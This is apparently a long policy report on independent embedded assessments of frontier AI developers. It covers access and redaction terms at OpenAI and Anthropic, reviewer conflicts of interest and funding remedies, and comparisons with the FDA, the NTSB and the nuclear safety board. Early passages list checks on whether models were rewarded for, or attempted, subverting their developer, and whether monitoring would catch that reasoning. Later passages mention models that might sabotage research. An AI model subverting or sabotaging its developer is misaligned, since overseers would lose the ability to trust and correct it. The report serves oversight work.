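The assessors had different amounts of influence over what they would assess. Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out closely matching claims in October as necessary for any developer that wants to continue safely. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it studies, but it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

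OpenAI also controls what Apollo sees within the agreed subjects. UA.News reports that the company may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable. That last condition is valuable but hard to enforce, because Apollo can't easily tell why OpenAI has withheld something Apollo has never seen.

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee with a serious concern therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved that employee.

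Even what an approved employee tells a reviewer may not reach the public. Under the terms reproduced by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule stops an assessor from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that exists only in someone's memory. When OpenAI declines, readers won't know whether the employee was mistaken or the company wanted to avoid embarrassment.

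The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* handle refusals better. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers will at least know which evidence exists and which of it OpenAI withheld.

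OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. That is a serious restriction, because internal models can do damage too, and OpenAI decides which models stay internal.

Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary. Reporting to the committee may matter more than anything Transluce publishes, because the committee normally learns about models from company managers and will now hear from someone who has examined the evidence independently.

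### The September pledge

Altman promised "employee-like access" on September 12, after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes what such access might involve. Assessors would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, called for continuous assessments and detailed reports at least every quarter. These would cover how a developer monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do, and how well its models are aligned. In October, METR suggested that researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright,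 the suggested access included training code and the company's simulation tools.

OpenAI's November terms fall short of employee-level access. An employee can normally talk to colleagues without getting approval first, read their messages, and stay longer than six weeks. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx noted that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. As thezvi points out, the four assessors also won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

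Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators.

Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really had an employee's access, and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He wrote that he asked colleagues why access was being negotiated when Altman had already promised it publicly, and that nobody had a good answer.

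The three have an obvious grievance, and outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. But anyone can check their main complaint by comparing the published terms with Altman's promise. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make the assessors' work harder, because employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders are likely to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

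In reply, OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards for embedded assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of standards, which Anthropic also acknowledges, doesn't explain much here, because nobody needs a standard to know that employees can read their colleagues' messages. OpenAI has a better defense, which is that access has expanded considerably. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of models. Now assessors can also examine training records and the company's own tests. They can also say when redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer pilot.

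### How to judge a redaction

METR had already developed a way to assess redactions in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. It reads the complete text and asks four questions:

- **Scope:** What kind of material did the developer remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** Does the developer's stated reason fit the material?
- **Balance:** Is the developer's interest in secrecy reasonable when weighed against the public's interest in knowing?
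- **Materiality:** Does the missing material bear on any substantive disagreement between the reviewer and the developer?

The public version of the Claude Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety passage was partly about Anthropic's own security. It still judged that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. METR said the redacted material had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

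The most useful question for readers is whether the redactions are material, because a developer can black out half a report without hiding anything important, or black out a single sentence that was decisive. Nobody can answer that question without seeing the redacted text.

These questions apply only to material that the developer wrote down and then removed. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included in the report what it disclosed in private correspondence, such as the problems with its side-task experiments. A developer could avoid an awkward redaction by leaving the material out from the start. METR partly makes up for this by marking where private information influenced its opinion.

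A reviewer should also state what it could not see. If a review mentions no problems with a developer's monitoring system, readers can't tell whether the reviewer checked it and found nothing wrong or never got access to it. They are then in the same position as Dye's decision-maker, and may give the developer credit for a check that never happened.

An assessor can tell readers in one sentence whether a developer has redacted important information from a report. METR did so in its study of four developers, stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo Research has negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. With such rights, an assessor can warn readers about missing evidence without revealing it.

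### Are the limits justified?

Disclosure can expose trade secrets, so even a developer with good results has a reason to keep quiet. In the earlier example, suppose that every developer has a score but that publishing it causes a loss equivalent to 0.1. Developers that score below 0.2 then stay silent. A developer at 0.2 would be judged at 0.1, the silent average, if it stayed silent, so its gain from publishing only just covers the loss. If showing the evidence to a reviewer in confidence causes a loss of only 0.02, the cut-off falls to 0.04. A confidential review can therefore bring out results that a developer would not publish, as long as the reviewer may pass on its conclusion.

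Leaks to rivals are a harder problem. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators will take proprietary information to competitors. The organizations that know the most about frontier models often work with several developers. METR, for example, studied internal models from four developers within a month. A researcher who learns at one company that a training method works will still know it when visiting the next. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols include, can help, but they also keep scarce experts from work they are qualified to do.

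Security is a good reason to delay publication but a weaker reason to keep assessors out. A published description of a gap in a company's monitoring would help attackers until the company closed the gap. GovAI argues that embedding assessors allows deeper access under stronger security controls, because they work inside the developer's own systems. The secure devices and escorts in the summer pilot are inconvenient, but they let assessors see sensitive material without taking it away.

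None of this fully explains why OpenAI should choose which employees an assessor may talk to. An assessor who can already study training data and unreleased models knows valuable secrets, so talking to one more researcher would probably add little to the risk of theft. The conversation might reveal unrelated plans, but OpenAI could rule out certain subjects instead of certain people. Choosing the people also makes assessors less likely to meet OpenAI's internal critics.

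Access to internal messages is harder to arrange because they contain personal matters, legal advice and business plans that have nothing to do with safety. The developer has good grounds to refuse unlimited access, but it could hand over the messages about a particular incident or decision. A reviewer can't request messages about an incident it doesn't know happened, so the developer would also need to give it a complete list of incidents.

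## What keeps a reviewer honest?

A reviewer that sees all the evidence may still report less than it found, or more than the evidence supports. It is more likely to be honest if the developer doesn't choose it, pay it or decide whether it can do another review. In an experiment in India, environmental auditors wrote far more accurate reports once they no longer worked for the factories they inspected. AI developers choose their own reviewers. Some pay them too, and even a reviewer that refuses payment needs the developer's permission to do the review.

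### Pressures in both directions

| Pressure | How it works | Pushes the reviewer to |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The developer pays for the review | Approve |
| Repeat business | The developer decides who gets the next contract | Approve |
| Future access | The developer decides who may study its next model | Approve |
| Jobs | The reviewer's staff may hope to work for the developer | Approve |
| Equity | Former employees of the developer may still own shares in it | Approve |
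| Shared beliefs | The two sides may have the same friends, training and assumptions | Either |
| Fear of blame | The public blames the reviewer if a model it approved causes harm | Object |

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were. Kalkar and colleagues recall that if one agency refused a bank the top rating, the bank could go to another. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that many people qualified to assess AI models come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time.

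A reviewer that takes no fee can still fear losing access to the models it reviews. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release, but got four. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that a review often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back its review and disclosed the terms. An evaluator that refused those terms might not have tested the model at all.

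Shared beliefs are harder to classify. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research center that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of these companies. Those ties might make METR more forgiving, but several of its main donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying the dangers of AI, which might make METR quicker to see danger. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts but find ideological conflicts much harder to identify.

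The pressures on a reviewer to approve and to object cancel out only by luck. Suppose that delaying a model costs $200 million and that a disaster would cost the public $10 billion. Objecting is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2%. But the reviewer would lose $1 million in contracts by objecting, and $10 million from damage to its reputation if it approved a model that caused a disaster. It will therefore object only if the chance of disaster is above 10%, so it will approve a model with a 5% chance.

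Now suppose a protected income reduces the cost of objecting to $100,000. The reviewer will object whenever the chance is above 1%, and hold back some models that are worth releasing. Protecting income can therefore replace one error with another, unless someone also checks the reviewer's objections.

### A supervisor who can be bought

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole studied a supervisor who can be bribed. In an AI version of his model, a board wants to know whether a new system is dangerous, the developer wants to release it, and a reviewer may find evidence of danger. The reviewer can hide evidence but can't invent it. If the reviewer reports finding nothing, the board can't tell whether that is true or whether the reviewer agreed with the developer to hide evidence.

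Tirole showed that the board can prevent such a deal only by making honesty worth at least as much to the reviewer as the developer would pay for silence. The board can reward the reviewer for producing evidence, or it can change its own decisions so that the developer gains less from hiding the evidence. Either approach leaves the board worse off, so a reviewer who can be bribed is less valuable to it than an honest one, even if no bribe is ever paid.

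Suppose the reviewer finds a dangerous flaw. Early release is worth $200 million to the developer, and a tenth of that, $20 million, could return to the reviewer as contracts. Nobody has to propose a bribe. The reviewer only needs to know that friendly reviewers get more work. If it conceals the flaw, there is a one in ten chance that someone finds out. A penalty, F, offsets the contracts only if:

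0.1 × F = $20 million

The penalty must therefore be $200 million, or $180 million if the reviewer also loses the contracts when caught. METR is unusually well funded for a nonprofit reviewer, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that it raised $71 million in six months. A smaller organization might have only $10 million to lose. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be $1 million, so any contracts worth more than that would tempt it. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose only half of the $20 million.

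A huge fine would also frighten honest reviewers, because a reviewer that missed a flaw can look just like one that hid it. Few organizations would accept work in which an honest mistake could bankrupt them. The prospect of ruin also doesn't always deter misconduct. Arthur Andersen, for example, collapsed after the Enron scandal.

Tirole's other remedy is to reward the reviewer for reporting the flaw, which here would mean paying at least $20 million. The reward would give the reviewer a reason to present every minor defect as a grave danger. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore ban extra payment for finding more failures, as well as payment for favorable results.

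Separation works better because it removes the temptation. If an independent fund awarded the contracts, the developer could not send the $20 million back to the reviewer, so no fine would be needed to outweigh it. Fines would still help deter other favors, such as the promise of a job, which are usually worth much less than $20 million.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on separation comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to commission environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor's report went to the state's pollution regulator, which could close the factory.

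The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- Each factory got an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checks).
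- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported a figure just under the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

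The factories under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary among factories). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator. An accurate report about an AI model may have less effect if nobody who reads it can punish the developer.

The experiment changed several things for auditors at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be easier to copy there than others. Central payment is the easiest, since it requires no additional reviewers.

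Random assignment is harder when few reviewers are qualified. Many firms can measure chimney smoke, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organizations in the world evaluate AI. Money alone won't quickly produce more. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites an interview in which METR's chief executive said it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its donations. Suppose only three organizations could judge whether a model might sabotage research, and two of them had close ties to its developer. A lottery would pick one of those two two-thirds of the time.

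A scheme could instead list the qualified reviewers for each kind of risk, remove those with a serious conflict of interest, and draw lots among the rest. If only one reviewer remained, the scheme could still choose at random which of that reviewer's tests a second team would repeat. A government institute would be a good second team because it doesn't depend on fees from developers.

Back-checks work well for measurements, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request. They are less useful for checking a reviewer's judgment of whether a safety case is convincing, because two honest experts may disagree. A bonus for accuracy would therefore have to be based on the measurements, and reviewers might then neglect the harder questions.

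### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

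Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with a practice built around Claude, and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture helps other companies use Claude, so it could lose customers as well as its evaluation contract if it wrote a damaging report. It will presumably also want to earn back its own $1 billion, and AI developers are the obvious clients. NPR found that neither company acknowledged a possible conflict in its press release.

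Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. Anthropic also considers the work urgent, and nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive. Anthropic plans to use other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work for other developers. A company of Accenture's size can probably recruit faster than a nonprofit, and it would survive losing Anthropic as a client.

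The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day. The joint group would almost certainly break the forum's rule against other significant business between evaluators and developers. The signatories also argue that evaluators need to know their funding will continue after an unflattering report, and need protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Some signatories run evaluation nonprofits that could compete with Accenture for this work, so the rule would suit them, though they would have to follow it too.

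Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published four weeks later, says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet these criteria because it is so large, but still fail the Forum's. The Forum's condition fits this case better because even a company that doesn't need Anthropic's money may not want to damage a product it helps to sell.

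### METR and its donors

Because METR takes no money from AI companies or their staff, an unfavorable report can't cost it a fee. It did not charge OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Infobae lists the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among its donors. But METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and for free computing power, and it has acknowledged that both encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

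David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff would probably fail the legal independence test for accountants, who can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

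Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably come into contact with the companies during their careers. METR's new conflict-of-interest policy reflects this problem by weighing possible bias against the skills a project needs. Bloomfield's point is a good reason to tolerate ties to former colleagues, but a weaker reason to tolerate close personal relationships, because a reviewing organization could often give the work to someone else on its staff.

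### How a developer rewards trust

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access comparable to an employee's. Six METR staff work in the third tier, and Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and company practices.

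SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and after the review Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. A developer has good reason to start cautiously with an evaluator it doesn't know. But this gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, which will see its work before deciding whether to promote it.

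In September, Amodei and OpenAI each endorsed editorial independence for evaluators. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

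Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord requires independent assessments without defining who may do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her description of the gap is easy to check against the accord.

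### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Breaks the link between a developer and its reviewer's pay | The reviewer still depends on the industry |
| Assignment by a third party | Stops a developer from shopping for a lenient reviewer | Few candidates for some risks |
| Fixed terms | Protect a reviewer from dismissal after a harsh report | Pressure returns before renewal |
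| Cooling-off periods | Make a job with the developer less tempting | Fewer experts may want to be reviewers |
| Published track records | Expose both leniency and false alarms | Disasters are too rare to count |
| Several reviewers at once | Make concealment harder | They may share the same blind spots |

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to pay assessors that the nonprofit chose. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of that range. That investment covers building capacity as well as paying for reviews, but its size suggests that leading developers could afford a levy.

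Under their plan, developers would join voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay in advance, because a voluntary fund lasts only as long as its contributors' goodwill. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board with an initial $130 million over six years. It can't take that money back, but the Board needs further contributions from Meta to continue. American public companies, by contrast, must pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors and face legal action if they don't.

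A levy does little good if the developer still picks the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues would give that choice to a committee whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict. Reviewers would submit work plans, and the committee would compare prices only among the technically adequate ones. A developer could object to a reviewer that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement. The reviewer would be paid at agreed stages, whatever it concluded.

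Britain's financial regulator has a less ambitious version. It can order a bank to undergo and pay for a review by a "skilled person", and can either appoint the reviewer itself or let the bank choose. An AI regulator could start this way without first building a fund, as long as it appointed the reviewer itself.

Fixed terms would also protect the reviewer. If a developer can't end a three-year appointment early, one harsh report does little harm to the reviewer's income. The pressure grows again as renewal approaches, so someone other than the developer should make that decision. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate reviewers instead, as British listed companies must do with their auditors. At Anthropic, however, a new evaluator may start with little access and no right to publish without approval. If so, frequent rotation would replace reviewers just as they became able to speak freely.

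A cooling-off period makes a reviewer's staff wait before they can work for a developer they have assessed. This gives the prospect of a job there less influence on their reviews, but it may also deter recruits whom reviewers badly need. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed a different restriction, which would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but leave the evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

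Kalkar and colleagues also want reviewers to step aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the developer, and would forbid reviewers to sell the developer advice. The second rule would have disqualified Arthur Andersen, but it might not cover Accenture, because Accenture's joint business with Anthropic largely serves other companies.

Published track records could discourage both kinds of error, but a reviewer's record on disasters takes a long time to become informative. Suppose 1% of the models a careful reviewer approves later cause a disaster, compared with 5% for a careless reviewer. After 20 approvals, the careful reviewer has an 82% chance of a clean record, and the careless one still has a 36% chance. Records of smaller predictions, such as how often a safeguard will fail in use, would become informative much sooner.

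Using several reviewers at once also makes concealment riskier. In the earlier example, suppose an independent second reviewer has a 60% chance of finding and reporting the flaw. The chance that the first reviewer's silence is discovered rises from 10% to 64%, and the penalty needed to deter that silence falls from $200 million to about $31 million. This works only if the second reviewer sees the same evidence and the developer can't buy its silence too. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for repeating tests, and neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the original reviewer could veto those tests.

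## How often is independent advice followed in medicine, transport and nuclear safety?

Decision-makers usually do what an established review body recommends. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows its outside committees in roughly 80% to 90% of cases. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the recommendations it has closed. But both rates include advice that matched what the decision-maker would have done anyway, so they don't show how often a reviewer changed a decision. A third US body, which reviews nuclear weapons sites, has the strictest rules on how recipients must reply to its advice.

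### The FDA's advisory committees

The FDA decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the United States. Before a difficult decision, it can convene a committee of outside medical and scientific experts and representatives of patients, the community and industry. The FDA division handling the product usually decides whether to consult a committee, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. FDA staff and the company present the evidence and answer questions, and the committee usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote. Federal law opens nearly all these meetings to the public.

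*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared 376 advisory committee votes on drugs and devices between 2008 and 2015 with what the FDA then did. The agency went against the committee 22% of the time, and more often when the committee was divided. Media coverage and committee members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference.

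The FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 of these disagreements and more lenient in 21, according to Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019). These counts overstate how cautious the agency is relative to its advisers, because committees vote in favor much more often than against. The FDA departed from 23% of favorable recommendations and a similar 19% of unfavorable ones, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019).

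A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), covered 409 meetings about prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with an outcome, the FDA had followed 262 (88%) by November 2022. For new drugs, the percentage depends heavily on when it is measured.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Followed one year later | Followed by November 2022 |
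|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that the committees later replaced with new ones.)

After one year, the FDA had followed favorable and unfavorable votes about equally often. It later approved more drugs from both groups, which raised the share of favorable votes it had followed and lowered the share of unfavorable ones. Many of these later approvals probably rested on new evidence, so the FDA had not necessarily overruled the committee. But it rarely asked the committee to review that evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs, and approved all eight after the committee voted in favor.

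The time limit also matters for safety measures, such as a new warning on a label. Zhang told Brennan that the FDA had gone against 13 of 27 safety votes, mostly by failing to act within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time and looked only at drugs, found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26.

The FDA sometimes knows more than its advisers. In 2019 a committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for a larger trial before approving selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, but the FDA approved it anyway. MedCity News reports that the FDA had seen confidential early results from the larger trial, provided by the trial's independent monitoring board. One committee member objected that the FDA should have waited until the data were public. Because the FDA had seen these results, it is hard to tell whether it ignored good advice or had better evidence.

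### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974, because the department's rules and operations might have contributed to an accident. The NTSB has much stronger rights to evidence than an FDA committee. The U.S. Code lets its investigators inspect and test aircraft and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". They can also get data straight from the wreckage, so an airline's account of a crash is only one of their sources. In 2025 they finished extracting recordings and other data from 529 devices, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

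The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. But when it sends one to the secretary of transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB posts the recommendations and replies in a free public database. This duty to reply does not cover companies that receive recommendations, including Tesla, but the NTSB asks them to answer within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

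The NTSB then grades each response as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", according to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. A recipient can propose a different solution, which counts as acceptable if the NTSB thinks it achieves the same purpose. The recommendation stays "open" until the NTSB considers the matter finished.

By the end of 2025, the NTSB had issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed more than 13,000. Its 82% success rate covers only the closed ones. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gave almost the same rate when the NTSB had issued about 12,100 recommendations, so the rate has barely changed in years. In 2025, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. Its web page *Safety Recommendations* gives lower counts for that year, 67 and 9, but a similar rate.

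Some agencies follow far fewer recommendations than average. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), an article on the railroad news site Trains.com, cites a journalism center's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that nearly 25% of recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

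Other recommendations remain open for years. In 2012 the NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard match its drug and alcohol testing of civilian staff after accidents to the rules for commercial shipping. The Coast Guard began testing civilian staff after accidents in 2018 and updated its policy for staff who direct ship traffic in 2023. The NTSB still judged the response unacceptable when it closed the recommendation in 2025.

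### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the secretary of energy on the safety of sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code's *Establishment* section makes the board independent and gives it five civilian members. The board's *Enabling Legislation* (2016) describes the secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these sites. This arrangement is the closest of the three to an AI company reviewing its own model, because the secretary both receives the advice and runs the sites under review.

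The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) section sets out how the secretary must respond:

1. The nuclear board sends the secretary a draft, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The final recommendation goes into the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the secretary accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publishes the answer. The nuclear board can allow up to 45 more days.
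4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the nuclear board must either reaffirm or revise its recommendation. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision and must send the reasons to six congressional committees as well as publish them.
5. For anything the secretary accepts, a plan is due within 90 days of the final decision, and the department should finish the work within a year of sending the plan. If it takes longer, the secretary must explain why to Congress.

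A recommendation that the secretary accepts at once should therefore take about a year and a half from draft to completion. If the secretary decides that a recommendation is impracticable because of the budget, or would interfere with the supply of nuclear weapons, the secretary must report this to the president and Congress. If the nuclear board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president decides instead of the secretary.

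The nuclear board's procedure goes further than the NTSB's. The secretary of transportation only has to give reasons once for refusing a recommendation, while the secretary of energy has to reconsider after hearing the board's reply and must defend a second refusal to the committees that control the department's budget. Neither secretary has to agree, and secrecy rules can keep some of the nuclear board's recommendations and the replies from the public.

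The U.S. Code used to give the nuclear board "ready access" to the facilities, staff and information it considered necessary. In 2019 Congress changed this to "prompt and unfettered access" and added that the right applies whatever hazard category the secretary gives a facility. This suggests that the department had used its own hazard ratings to keep the board out of some facilities. The contractors who run many of these sites still have to cooperate only as far as their contracts require or they agree to.

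The 2019 changes also bar the nuclear board from publishing legally protected information it receives, including records of officials' discussions before a decision. The board may therefore read some internal discussions that it can't quote in public, whereas OpenAI's assessors can't read the company's internal messages.

| | FDA committees | NTSB | Nuclear board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | What the FDA and the company present | Its own investigation, with legal powers | Sites, staff and information it considers necessary |
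| Duty to reply | No public reply described | 90 days, with reasons for refusal | 45 days, with a second decision after a refusal |
| Who measures acceptance | Outside researchers | The NTSB itself | The law does not ask for a rate |
| Result | 78% to 88% followed | 82% of closed recommendations carried out | No comparable rate |

Congress requires the nuclear board to report each year on how safety at the sites has improved, how much of the improvement came from the board's work, and which problems remain. Those are better questions than how many recommendations the secretary accepted, but much harder to quantify.

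### How a high rate can mislead

Two groups can agree often without influencing each other. One year after the votes on new drugs in Daval and colleagues' study, 69% of the drugs had received a favorable vote and the FDA had approved 63%. If the votes and the decisions had nothing to do with each other, they would still have matched about 55% of the time:

0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.37 = 0.55

The FDA's decisions matched the committee's advice 86% of the time, so the two are connected, though this may be because both looked at the same trials. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations: the committee convinced the FDA, it predicted what the FDA was already going to do, or the FDA arranged the meeting to get the answer it wanted. The agreement rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

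The FDA can also affect the agreement rate by choosing when to consult its advisers. Suppose an agency has 100 decisions to make. It and its advisers would independently agree on 80 and disagree on 20, and the agency would follow the advice in half of the disagreements. It would therefore follow the advice in 90 cases, though the advice would change only 10 decisions. If it stopped consulting its advisers on the 20 contested cases, the agreement rate would rise to 100% and the advice would change no decisions.

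Daval and colleagues counted 50 FDA advisory committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, takes this decline as a sign that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. However, Daval and colleagues found that agreement between the FDA and its committees stayed fairly steady as meetings became rarer. It should have risen if the FDA were mainly avoiding contested cases. They suggest that the decline may partly reflect the cost of preparing for meetings, the pandemic and greater reliance on the FDA's own reviews.

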